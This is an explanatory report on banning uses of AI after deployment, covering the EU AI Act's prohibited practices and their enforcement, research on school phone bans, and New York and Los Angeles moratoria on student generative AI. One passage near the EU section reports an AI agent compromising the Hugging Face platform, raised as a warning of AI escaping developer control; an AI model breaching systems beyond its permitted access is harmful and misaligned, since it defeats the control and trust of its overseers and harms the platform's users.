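# Banning Uses of AI After Deployment: Precedents from School Phone Bans to Deepfake Laws

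## What it means to ban a use of AI that is already widespread

A ban on a use of artificial intelligence (AI) forbids one application of the technology, such as inferring employees' emotions from their faces, while the technology itself stays legal. Governments and institutions made similar rules for other technologies long before AI. Schools forbid phones in classrooms where nearly every pupil owns one, and an international treaty ended most production of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories and households worldwide relied on. Because AI has had such rules for only a few years, much of the evidence on whether they work comes from these older cases.

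The word "ban" covers several kinds of rule, and people arguing about banning AI often mean different ones. A use ban forbids a particular application but leaves the product on sale. In the European Union (EU), for example, an employer may give staff a chatbot but may not use software that infers their emotions. An access ban withholds a whole product from a country or group of people, for any purpose. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, for instance, after an order from the country's data protection authority. A development ban forbids building the technology, or building it beyond a set level. An example would be a law against training any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Any of these bans can be a moratorium, which has an end date or a stated condition for lifting it.

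A use ban requires the most from whoever enforces it, because they have to tell the forbidden use from the permitted ones, though it seems the mildest kind of ban because it leaves every other use alone. Telling uses apart is hard with a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many tasks, since both kinds of request go to the same system. An access ban avoids this problem by blocking every use. A development ban also avoids it, but restrains people who have not yet harmed anyone.

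### Where a ban acts

Every ban needs an enforcement point, which is the party or place it acts on. The choice of enforcement point determines what the enforcer must be able to see.

There are usually few makers, so a regulator can contact all of them. To enforce a ban against a maker, the regulator must know what the system can do and what the company built it for, which requires documents, tests and sometimes access to the model itself. The maker must also still control the system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but it can do neither for copies people have already downloaded of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

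An enforcer that targets distributors, such as app stores, search engines and web hosts, can look only at what they offer and ignore how the model works. The EU took this approach when its ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent questions that day to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. This approach can miss software shared by private link or offered on an obscure website.

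Users are the hardest to watch because there are many of them and much of their AI use takes place in private, on their own devices. Police can sometimes detect a banned use from its result, if a victim complains or a file carries traces of its origin. Without a complaint or such traces, the ban depends mostly on people's willingness to obey it.

A ban that covers a particular place is much easier to enforce. A teacher who keeps phones out of a classroom only has to spot a phone, not know what is on it, and the person in charge of the building watches for violations as part of the job. But the ban applies only inside the building, so a pupil can still go home and have a chatbot write an essay. This is one form of circumvention, which means obtaining the banned use by another route. Other forms include using a second phone, a foreign website, or a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear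 to come from another country.

### Early and late bans

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston in England, described a problem of timing now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody can foresee the harms well because they appear only with wide use. By then the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and keeping technologies easy to correct.

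A use of AI becomes harder to ban as it spreads, for several reasons. More voters use it, and the revenue it brings in pays for lawyers and lobbyists. People let older skills and tools lapse, so the same ban disrupts more after five years of use than after one. Copies spread beyond anyone's reach, which can happen within days of release for open-weight models. Integration is probably the least visible obstacle. Other firms build a model into their own products, so banning the model breaks software whose customers may not have known they relied on it.

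By the time a use of AI is widespread, legislators have a fair idea of the harm it does, but banning it is harder than it would have been earlier.

### Three tests for a ban

Asking whether a ban "worked" combines three questions that can have different answers. Compliance is how much the banned use falls once the ban applies. Effect on harm is how much the harm that motivated the ban falls. Durability is whether the ban survives attempts at repeal, court challenges, exemptions and weaker enforcement.

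In a hypothetical town, 80 of 100 landlords screen tenants with AI software that rejects 30% of applicants from one poor district and 10% of everyone else. The council bans landlords from using it, and a year later only 8 still do, a 90% drop. But the landlords who stopped now screen by postcode instead, and they reject 29% of applicants from the same district. Most landlords complied with the ban, but it hardly reduced the harm to those applicants.

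Alternatively, suppose that 40 of the 80 landlords had ignored the council, but the vendor, worried about publicity, had removed the postcode from its model. Refusals in the district might then have dropped to 12% even though half the users were still breaking the rule. Either result could be undone if, two years later, the council exempted owners of more than fifty flats and those owners held most of the flats in town.

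Some of the tests are also harder to run well than others. People hide a forbidden use, so surveys tend to understate it. Measuring a ban's effect on harm requires estimating what would have happened without it, usually by comparison with similar places that had no ban. If the harm has never occurred, there are no cases to count, so observers can judge the ban only by compliance and durability.

### The EU's list of prohibited practices

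Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the best-developed statutory list of banned AI uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the Act the first law anywhere to draw "red lines" for AI, a common term for non-negotiable bans on certain AI behaviours or uses. Earlier red lines came mostly from company policies and non-binding guidelines.

Nearly every entry on the AI Act's list of banned practices forbids placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it stood after changes in July 2026, reproduces the Act's definitions. "Placing on the market" is the first commercial supply of a system in the EU, whether for money or free. "Putting into service" is supplying a system to the organisation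 that will first use it, or starting up one's own, for its intended purpose. The Act leaves "use" undefined. The same clause therefore bans a company in Lyon from selling an app that reads call-centre workers' emotions (placing on the market), a bank from switching on one it built in-house (putting into service), and an insurer from running the purchased app on its staff (use).

The verbs therefore cover both makers and users. They fit distributors less well, because the Act has a separate term for passing on a system after its first supply, "making available on the market", and Article 5 does not use it. That may be part of why the Commission wrote to the app stores under another law, the Digital Services Act.

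The original list had eight entries:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same condition about harm
- scoring people over time on their behaviour or personality, where the score brings unjustified treatment or treatment in an unrelated context
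- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce such things as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
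- identifying people live in public spaces for law enforcement, with listed exceptions

The July 2026 amendment added two more, on sexual images of real people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material.

Much of the eventual argument will be over qualifiers such as "solely" and "untargeted". A crime-prediction tool that adds one objective fact to a personality profile no longer relies "solely" on the profile, and a company can say that its scraping was targeted. In *Prohibited practices*, the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, expects to assess each case on its own facts, with the help of non-binding Commission guidelines.

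The EU AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it puts no obligations on individuals who use AI for purely personal ends. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The bans in Article 5 therefore apply to sale and use rather than development. A firm may build a social-scoring system in its laboratory without breaking Article 5 until it sells the system or puts it into service. An open-source licence exempts a developer from much of the Act, but not from these bans.

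The top fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A company with sales of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a start-up with sales of €2 million up to €140,000. The ceiling for an EU institution is only €1.5 million, and each member state decides how far its own authorities can be fined. This leaves a gap, because police forces and welfare offices are among the most likely users of several banned practices.

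Three sets of bodies enforce the list. The European Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor handles the EU's own institutions. National authorities handle everything else, and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Member states had to name those authorities by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for 8 of the 27 member states.

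The EU AI Act's prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, with no grace period for systems already in use, although the Act spares many older systems in its "high-risk" class, which it permits under strict conditions. Published accounts disagree about when enforcement starts. The Future of Privacy Forum dates it from 2 August 2025 and the Commission from 2 August 2026. The Act's structure seems to explain the disagreement. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* points out that the power to investigate and the rules on fines are in different chapters, which took effect a year apart. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Two EU countries probe AI Act's bans, but legal challenges loom*, warned that any fine from the year in between would invite a court challenge. For the first eighteen months of the bans, the practices were illegal but the powers to enforce the bans were incomplete.

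No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026, though member states report their fines to the Commission only once a year, so a small one could have gone unnoticed. Bertuzzi reported in April 2025 that two countries were looking into six possible violations, but no resulting penalty has been reported. The closest thing to a sanction was a formal warning, without a fine, that Italy's data protection authority issued in May 2026. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* identifies the recipient as Myndoor, a firm near Milan whose plug-in analysed workplace chat messages to infer employees' stress. Whether the ban covers the plug-in is open to dispute, since the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, and the plug-in read typed text.

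Regulators have been more willing to use other powers. The same Italian authority fined the chatbot company Character.AI under data protection law in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*. The AI Office first used its new investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, under the separate rules for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

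Firms may have dropped the banned practices to avoid the risk of a fine, so an absence of fines does not show that the bans failed, but it is very hard to tell whether they worked. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the list of prohibitions, drew on a database of 3,791 AI incidents worldwide between January 2024 and May 2025. The entries were short summaries, mostly of news coverage, and the Commission judged them too thin to support exact proportions. Member states told the Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge the prohibitions. It is therefore unknown whether firms are complying or whether the bans have reduced harm. The prohibitions do look durable so far. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the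 prohibitions in Article 5 kept their dates and grew by two entries, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

During that review, one member state suggested banning AI systems meant to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing law covered the danger well enough and marked it for monitoring. The Act addresses the largest dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI, by putting duties on the providers of the most advanced models rather than by banning anything outright.

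Some people think this falls far short because they believe advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They want bans in advance because nobody could correct the rule after a harm of that size. They worry that a system might escape its developers' control. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts saw a warning of this in July 2026, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised the developer platform Hugging Face.

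## Phone bans in schools

School phone bans are a clear example of a use ban, since pupils can still own phones. In most places they are almost as new as the EU's AI prohibitions, whose effects hardly anyone has measured so far. But researchers have already measured how much less pupils use their phones under the bans and whether they learn more, in one case using test scores from 3.3 million children.

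France banned phones in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018. Florida passed the first statewide law in the United States in 2023, and Education Week (2025) reported that other states copied it faster than education policy usually moves. By late October 2026, at least 40 states and the District of Columbia required school districts to ban or restrict phones, according to *Which States Ban or Restrict Cellphones in Schools?* (Prothero, Langreo and Klein, 2024), a tally that is still updated. Worldwide, 58% of countries had a national ban by March 2026, up from 24% in June 2023, according to UNESCO figures in Business Today (2026).

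### Who wanted the bans

Teachers were the strongest supporters of phone bans. Education Next's *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?* cites a 2024 survey by the National Education Association, the largest US teachers' union, in which 90% of teachers favoured a ban during class and 83% a ban for the whole school day. In 2025, 70% of principals told RAND, a research organisation, that bans improve the atmosphere at school. In the same survey, only one in ten students supported a ban.

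Parents were less sure. In 2024, 56% told the National Parents Union, an advocacy group, that students should sometimes be able to use their phones at school. Two years later, parents leaned towards supporting even a very strict ban, with phones locked in pouches all day. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of parents and their teenage children, conducted with the polling firm Gallup. On a scale from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support), parents averaged 0.37 and the teenagers −0.35. *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* (Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff, 2026) found that 41% of adults who live with a teenager would remove all screens from high school classrooms, compared with 16% of teenagers.

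The people most opposed to the bans were therefore mostly too young to vote. Adults who objected usually worried about reaching their child in an emergency. PBS quoted Tinya Brown, whose daughter attended a Georgia high school where a shooting killed two students and two teachers. Brown said parents had learned what was happening only through text messages. Legislators could address much of this objection while keeping the ban, and many states included exemptions for emergencies, medical needs and disabilities.

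Neither party opposed school phone bans. CBS News' *Half of states now have laws that ban or regulate cellphones* quotes a Connecticut Democrat calling phones "a cancer on our kids" and reports that Republicans feel much the same. Families also kept buying phones for their children, so phone makers lost few if any sales and had little obvious reason to spend money fighting the bans.

### From backpacks to locked pouches

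School phone rules differ in the hours they cover and in where students must keep their phones. The mildest, such as Florida's 2023 law, forbid phones only during lessons. Teachers have to enforce these rules again several times a day, because students take their phones out at lunch or in the corridor and then have to put them away. A "bell-to-bell" rule covers the whole school day, which is stricter for students but in some ways easier for staff, since any phone in sight breaks the rule.

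Where phones are stored probably matters more to a teacher than which hours the ban covers. Under a "no-show" rule, students keep their phones in a pocket or backpack and must not take them out. The teacher has to notice a phone under a desk, decide whether it is worth stopping the lesson, and then win the argument with the student. Some teachers ignore the phones, and students learn which teachers do. Collecting phones at the classroom door reduces this work to one check per lesson.

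Some schools go further and have students lock their phones in pouches. The main supplier is Yondr, founded in 2014, which first became known for keeping phones out of concerts. Students put their phones into a fabric case with a magnetic lock when they arrive, carry the case all day, and open it on a magnetic base as they leave. Nearly 5,000 US schools used the pouches by 2026. Staff still have to check at the entrance that each student has locked a phone away, but after that teachers only have to deal with students who got round the lock. The Harvard economist Thomas Kane gave this as the main attraction in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Schools that ban cellphones see uptick in test scores* (2026). The school no longer depends on every teacher being equally firm, and students no longer have to ignore a usable phone within reach. Locking all the phones in one central place, or keeping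 them off campus, has the same advantages.

Most American students still attend schools with looser rules. In the Gallup survey, 39% reported a bell-to-bell rule, 48% a rule that allowed phones between lessons or at lunch, and 13% no school-wide restriction. About half had to keep phones out of sight (a "no-show" rule), 16% had to store them in lockers and 8% in pouches. Among schools that bought pouches and whose teachers answered a separate survey, 62% had previously had a no-show rule and 23% had had no formal policy. The studies of pouches therefore mostly measure the effect of moving from weak rules to strict ones.

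### How much phone use fell

Allcott and colleagues knew from Yondr's records which schools had adopted pouches and when. Teachers at those schools estimated that the share of students using phones for personal reasons in class fell from 61% before the pouches to 13% afterwards. Location data from the firm Advan also showed a drop, but a much smaller one. Advan records a "ping" when an app on a phone requests its location, which usually happens while someone is using the app. Pings from school buildings during lesson time fell by about 30% by the third year with pouches.

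The two figures can be reconciled because the ping data understate the drop in students' phone use, and the teachers' reports probably overstate it. Advan cannot separate students' phones from those of teachers and visitors, and a phone that is switched on can send pings from inside a pouch. Suppose a school produces 100 pings in an hour: 40 from adults, 20 from students' phones that are on but idle, and 40 from phones that students are using. If students cut their use by 80%, total pings fall by only 32%. For this reason, Allcott and colleagues treat the ping figure as a conservative minimum. The teachers were describing the old policy from memory, and most of them liked the new one (satisfaction with the school's phone policy rose from 26% to 75%).

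*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025), a study of one large Florida school district, supports this explanation. It also used Advan data, but subtracted phone activity on days when only staff were in the building. The remaining activity, which should be mostly from students, fell much further. In high schools, daily phone visits dropped from 46 per 100 students to 10 in the first year, then rose to 13. In middle schools, they fell from 62 to 31 and then to 24. These are before-and-after figures with no outside schools for comparison, so changes in phone settings or in Advan's sample could account for some of the drop.

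The Florida district required students to keep their phones out of sight for the whole school day, but it didn't use pouches. From September 2023, it confiscated phones and could suspend students who broke the rule. A school can apparently reduce phone use by a large amount without pouches if it is willing to punish students.

The bans look less effective in students' own accounts. RAND's *Stricter Cell Phone Policies Associated with Reductions in Student Phone Use* (2026) describes a national survey of middle and high school students in December 2025. Even where the rules banned phone use for the whole school day, half of students said they checked their phones in class at least once a day, and about a sixth said they did so more than five times. Under the most lenient rules, about eight in ten checked at least once. RAND's number is much higher than Allcott and colleagues' partly because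 RAND counted students who checked only once, while Allcott and colleagues asked teachers what share of students use their phones in class. RAND's strictest group also included many schools without pouches.

In the RAND survey, 56% of students said they had tried at least one way around the rules, such as keeping the phone in a pocket or using a smartwatch instead. Teachers' strictness seemed to matter. Among students with very strict teachers, 17% kept a phone in their pocket, compared with 50% of those whose teachers were only a little strict. This difference doesn't prove that strictness was the cause, since strict teachers may also work in more orderly schools.

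### Enforcement over the school year

A phone ban can work at the start of the school year and be much weaker by spring. Silver and colleagues, at the University of Southern California (USC), surveyed a national panel of teenagers in October 2025 and again in May 2026. The share who said they ever used their phones during core classes rose from 28% to 42%. The rules had not changed, but 44% of the teenagers said their teachers had become less strict about them. Only 13% of the adults they lived with thought enforcement had slackened.

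The researchers can only guess at the reasons. Students may have worked out how to get around the rules, or taken more risks after seeing others go unpunished. Teachers spend the first weeks of a year on classroom routines and later have material to cover, so they may have enforced the rules less. Some teenagers may also have been more candid the second time.

Phone use in class rose more slowly under stricter rules. The share using phones rose from 25% to 35% under bell-to-bell bans, and from 32% to just over 50% under looser rules. Allcott and colleagues' location data are also somewhat reassuring about pouches, because phone activity fell further in the second and third years than in the first. But those data are averages over whole school years, so they would hide a rise in phone use from autumn to spring that reset each September.

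The laws look more durable than their day-to-day enforcement. In 2025, Florida extended its ban from lessons to the whole school day in elementary and middle schools.

### Effects on learning

The bans' effects on learning are harder to measure than their effects on phone use. Test scores change for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison could credit the ban with a change that something else caused. Comparing schools with and without pouches is no better, because the schools that bought pouches were already poorer, more urban and lower-scoring.

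Economists usually handle this with difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Teachers reported that in-class phone use fell by 48 percentage points at schools that adopted pouches. At other schools it fell by 25 points over a comparable period, partly because some of them had introduced milder rules of their own. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 23 points as the extra effect of pouches. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pouches. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, and the result is much less trustworthy if they didn't.

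Allcott and colleagues compared test scores at nearly 1,800 schools that adopted phone pouches between 2023 and 2025 with scores at about 40,000 schools that had not, adjusting for size, poverty, race and location. The two groups' scores had moved together before the pouches were adopted. Afterwards, the average effect was −0.002 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and about two-thirds of students usually score within one standard deviation of the average. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an average gain above roughly 0.008 standard deviations.

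That average combines a small gain in high school maths, of about 0.024 standard deviations, with an even smaller loss in middle schools. Allcott and colleagues tentatively suggest that younger students find other ways to be disruptive without their phones. Phone activity also fell less in middle schools, so those schools may have had the trouble of enforcing a new rule for less benefit. The paper dates from May 2026, and its overall result was still near zero after a September revision, according to Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*.

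In November a group at Harvard, Dartmouth and the testing organisation NWEA reported that strict bans with pouches slightly raised students' progress, by about 0.01 standard deviations a year in both maths and reading. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) covered 3.3 million students at 4,600 schools, about 800 of which used pouches. It followed each student's progress from autumn to spring on a single test, whereas Allcott and colleagues had only school averages from tests that differ between states.

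The Harvard-led team thought low scorers might gain most, because American scores have fallen most among the weakest students, but found no sign of this. Fewer students had large losses in reading, though, whatever level they started from. Kane, a member of the team, thinks some children are more distractible and that removing phones keeps them from having a bad year.

They also looked at statewide bans and found gains of 0.015 to 0.019 standard deviations in some subjects. But scores in the states that passed bans were already moving differently from scores elsewhere before the bans, which is a warning sign for this method. They do not claim that the laws caused the gains.

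Every school in the Florida district that Figlio and Özek studied had the same ban, so they compared the third of schools where students had used phones most beforehand with the third where they had used them least. They reasoned that a ban should change more where there was more phone use to stop. Scores in the heavy-use schools improved by 0.6 percentile points more than in the light-use schools overall, and by 1.1 more on the spring test in the second year. The gains were concentrated among boys and in middle and high schools. This comparison probably understates the ban's effect, since the light-use schools may also have benefited.

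In the Florida study, the ban may have raised test scores partly by improving attendance. Unexcused absences fell by 5% to 10%, mostly among older students, and Figlio and Özek calculate that this could account for nearly half of the improvement in test scores in middle and high schools. Allcott and colleagues found no improvement in attendance nationally, so it is unclear whether this would happen elsewhere.

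These three American results differ less than the headlines about them. A rise of 0.6 percentile points for a mid-range student is about 0.015 standard deviations, so the estimates are roughly 0, 0.01 and 0.015. All three effects are too small for a teacher to notice in a class of thirty.

### Whether a hundredth of a standard deviation matters

A gain of 0.01 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 50.4th. On a test with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the gain would be one point.

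Burland and colleagues prefer to describe the effect as one to two weeks of extra teaching a year, which sounds larger but is the same size. They equate a drop of a little under 0.3 standard deviations in eighth grade with about one school year of learning. Over a 36-week year, each week is worth about 0.008 standard deviations, so 0.01 standard deviations is a bit more than a week.

Kane argues that an effect this small matters because it could add up. US scores had been falling slightly each year since 2013, before the pandemic made the decline much worse, and a gain of 0.01 standard deviations is about half of that earlier annual loss. If a ban adds the same amount every year, an average student who spends seven years under one would finish 0.07 standard deviations ahead, at about the 53rd percentile.

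Pouches are also cheap, at around $425 a classroom according to Kane. One extra week of teaching would cost more than four times as much, since a teacher paid $70,000 for a 36-week year costs over $1,900 a week. Tutoring raises scores far more than pouches do, but it can cost thousands of dollars per student.

Thomas Dee, a Stanford economist and one of Allcott's co-authors, doesn't accept the extrapolation. He told The Korea Times (*Do school phone bans help students learn?*, 2026) that the estimates were "small, sensitive and based on just a few years of phone bans". Barshay, an education journalist, points out that researchers usually consider even a tenth of a standard deviation quite small, and the Harvard-led estimate for maths and reading combined was 0.0087 standard deviations.

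The cost argument seems right if the gain is real, but an effect this small could come from a slight mismatch between the two groups of schools, and the $425 leaves out staff time and the disruption of the first year. The accumulation argument is shakier. If pouches added 0.01 every year, students should be about 0.03 ahead after three years, but Allcott and colleagues' estimates for the second and third years are slightly below zero. Those estimates are too imprecise to refute Kane, particularly because few schools had reached a third year, but they don't support his argument. Burland and colleagues themselves say they have too few schools with long-standing bans to know whether the effect grows.

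Perhaps the bans work as intended, but phones in class were never the main problem. Figlio told The Hechinger Report that students often move their texting, games and social media to their laptops. Phone use at home may also do more damage than use at school, through lost sleep and rushed homework, and school rules have little effect on it. In The Lens' *Phone bans improve learning, study finds* (2026), Dee raised the possibility that phone use at school "simply isn't the child-development problem we thought it might be". Existing studies can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody has linked individual students' time on social media to their performance at school.

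Studies from other countries are inconclusive too. In England, a 2016 study by Beland and Murphy found that bans raised exam scores, mainly among low achievers. In Sweden, a 2020 study by Kessel and colleagues found no similar effect. In Norway, Abrahamsson found less bullying, along with better grades and fewer mental health consultations among girls only.

Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the places and periods. The English data cover bans introduced no later than 2012, when far fewer teenagers had smartphones. Swedish schools had relied on computers for decades, so students still had other screens when phones were taken away. The largest gains come from the only randomised trial so far, in India. Researchers there assigned some college students to leave their phones in cubbyholes before class, and grades rose, especially for weaker students. The gains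 may have been larger because those classrooms had few laptops, so removing the phones removed nearly all the digital distraction.

### Suspensions and well-being

The clearest early effect of the bans was more punishment. Allcott and colleagues estimate that suspensions rose by about 16% in the year a school adopted pouches, then returned to roughly their earlier level. In the Florida district, the ban raised first-year suspensions by 12% at schools with heavy phone use relative to schools with light use. In-school suspensions rose by about 30% for Black students but did not change significantly for white or Hispanic students. Most of the increase faded by the second year, though more slowly in middle and high schools.

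Schools can avoid at least part of this harm. Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025) describes one school that made students leave their phones in a lockbox. When students broke the rule, the principal kept their phones until a parent came to collect them, rather than suspending the students. He sent about 20 students to summer school after the first year of the ban, compared with roughly 80 the year before, though state test scores barely changed. This is an anecdote from one school, with no comparison group, but it suggests that a school can enforce a ban without sending children home.

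Allcott and colleagues found that students' reported well-being also fell at first and later recovered. It dropped by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year with pouches and was 0.16 above its starting level by the third. That later gain is far larger than any in test scores, but it is less certain because relatively few schools ran the well-being survey and different schools account for the drop and the rise. The drop comes mainly from schools that adopted pouches in 2025, for which the researchers have only one year of data, and the rise comes from schools that started earlier. The early adopters may simply have handled the change better.

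Silver and colleagues surveyed the same panel over a single year, which avoids part of this problem. In October, 48% of teenagers said their school's phone rules made them less happy, and by May 27% did. Weaker enforcement does not seem to explain the change, because teenagers who reported laxer teachers had not shifted their views noticeably more than the rest. Most of the change was from "negative" to "no impact", so it looks more like students got used to the rule than benefited from it.

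The bans might also have pushed phone use into the evening. In the USC panel, 30% of teenagers said the school rules led them to use their phones more outside school, 12% said less, and 58% said the rules made no difference. Allcott and colleagues found no measurable change in how likely students thought a schoolmate was to bully them online, perhaps because much of that bullying happens after school.

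### Why schools could enforce a ban

Schools cut phone use substantially among people who mostly didn't want to comply. They had several advantages that other regulators often lack.

The ban applies only at school, where students arrive through a few doors at a known time and every classroom already has an adult in it. Because it ends with the school day, it was modest enough for parents to accept. Australia's age limit for social media, by contrast, is meant to restrict what teenagers do at home as well.

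Teachers already have authority in school, so they can confiscate a phone on the spot and return it at the end of the day without going to court. Enforcement works better on younger children. Under the strictest rules in the RAND survey, about 20% of seventh graders checked their phones in class, compared with about 80% of students in their final year of high school.

A phone is also easy to see, whereas a teacher looking at the back of a laptop can't tell an essay from a group chat. School districts that ban generative AI have the same problem when the chatbot runs on a computer the student is supposed to be using. Meta may now take on some of the enforcement for social media, because it agreed in a legal settlement to restrict minors' use of its products during the school day, among other times. If Meta applies the restriction to accounts, it would cover laptops as well as phones.

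Finally, the hardware was cheap and simple. Locking pouches cost about $25 each and let a school replace hundreds of small confrontations a day with one check at the entrance. Staff do have to check what goes into each pouch, because some students have locked away a spare phone or a rock of about the same shape, according to The Korea Times.

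## Bans on student use of generative AI

The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, have each banned student use of generative AI twice. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. The first bans covered only the chatbot ChatGPT, and both districts abandoned them within months. The second bans, announced on 2 September 2026, are much broader and have support from organised groups. But schools have less control over AI than over phones, which staff can collect at the door.

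### The first bans, 2022–23

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York's education department confirmed in January 2023 that students and teachers could no longer open the site on its devices or networks. The department had blocked the site in December after schools asked it to, according to Government Technology. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that the department cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon blocked the chatbot too.

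The block was easy to impose. Education Week (2023) reported that New York simply added ChatGPT to its existing list of restricted websites, which included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube. But the list worked only on the department's own devices and networks, so students could still open ChatGPT on a phone with a mobile connection or do all their homework with it on a family laptop.

By February, New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was looking for "guardrails" that would let schools use ChatGPT (City & State, *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it*, 2023). He lifted the block in May. In his essay *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he blamed the original decision on "knee-jerk fear" and argued that students would work in a world where they had to understand AI. By October the district was setting up an AI policy lab (Klein, *180 Degree Turn*, 2023). Los Angeles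 also loosened its policy, but more slowly. Its superintendent said in August 2023 that he was considering a more permissive policy, and the district later let students aged 13 and over use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship.

Banks's stated reasons were probably not the only ones. The block did little to stop cheating on homework, where it is easiest, and it took the tool away from teachers as well as students. There was also no organised group of parents to object when the districts dropped their bans.

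### What changed by 2026

Parents had organised by the time the districts tried again. The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026) describes complaints in more than a dozen states about school software, student data, and games and videos on school laptops. Los Angeles became a centre of the movement, and one mother there campaigned to help families opt out of a maths and reading app. The city's school district had also withdrawn an AI assistant after the supplier went bankrupt and a whistleblower raised concerns about student data.

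Campaigners for bans on generative AI in schools used the phone bans as a model. Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) argued in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI* that schools had taken years to recognise the risks of phones and should not wait as long with AI. Phone bans have since turned out to have tiny effects on test scores, but the argument was mainly about acting before the evidence is complete.

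In New York, a petition by the education activist Leonie Haimson, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked the incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to pause both new contracts and existing tools. In March 2026 the district instead first proposed a traffic-light system that put almost all student uses of AI in the yellow category and left the decision to individual teachers. The proposal drew about 6,500 public comments, according to Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026). The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. In August, weeks before the New York school year began, Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many students who use its classroom software.

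Support for restricting AI in schools crossed party lines. Klein (2026) notes in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* that Mamdani, a democratic socialist, took a position similar to that of Utah's Republican legislature, which had barred schools from using AI to grade students' work. President Trump had ordered more AI in schools, while his Surgeon General's office recommended less screen time.

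Los Angeles blocked student use of AI without a vote of its elected school board. The board had unanimously approved a resolution on screen time in April, covered in Langreo and Prothero's (2026) *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*, and adopted the resulting policy in June. Neither vote set limits on AI. Senior administrators then imposed the block on their own authority, in what they considered the spirit of the June vote. Board members found out on 2 September, at the first meeting of a committee they had created to write an AI policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use*. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches to give thanks instead. One board member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the ban but was uneasy that the board had never authorised it.

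Administrators who can impose a ban without a vote can presumably lift it the same way, but Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition this time if either district retreats as it did in 2023.

### What the two moratoria cover

New York's ban is stricter for young children than for teenagers, while Los Angeles treats all ages alike. The table's New York entries are based on the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) and the district's rules in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The Los Angeles entries are based on Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* and K-12 Dive.

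| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Ban from preschool to grade 8, limited use in grades 9–12 | All grades |
| Students under the full ban | Nearly 600,000, two-thirds of enrolment | About 378,000 |
| Where it applies | Software that schools use with students | District laptops and tablets, and district accounts on personal devices |
| Tools withdrawn | AI features of at least 38 products, or the whole product if the AI will not switch off | Any site or app that the district's web filter classes as an AI tool |
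| Exemptions | Assistive technology for students with disabilities, tools for English learners, career courses | None announced |
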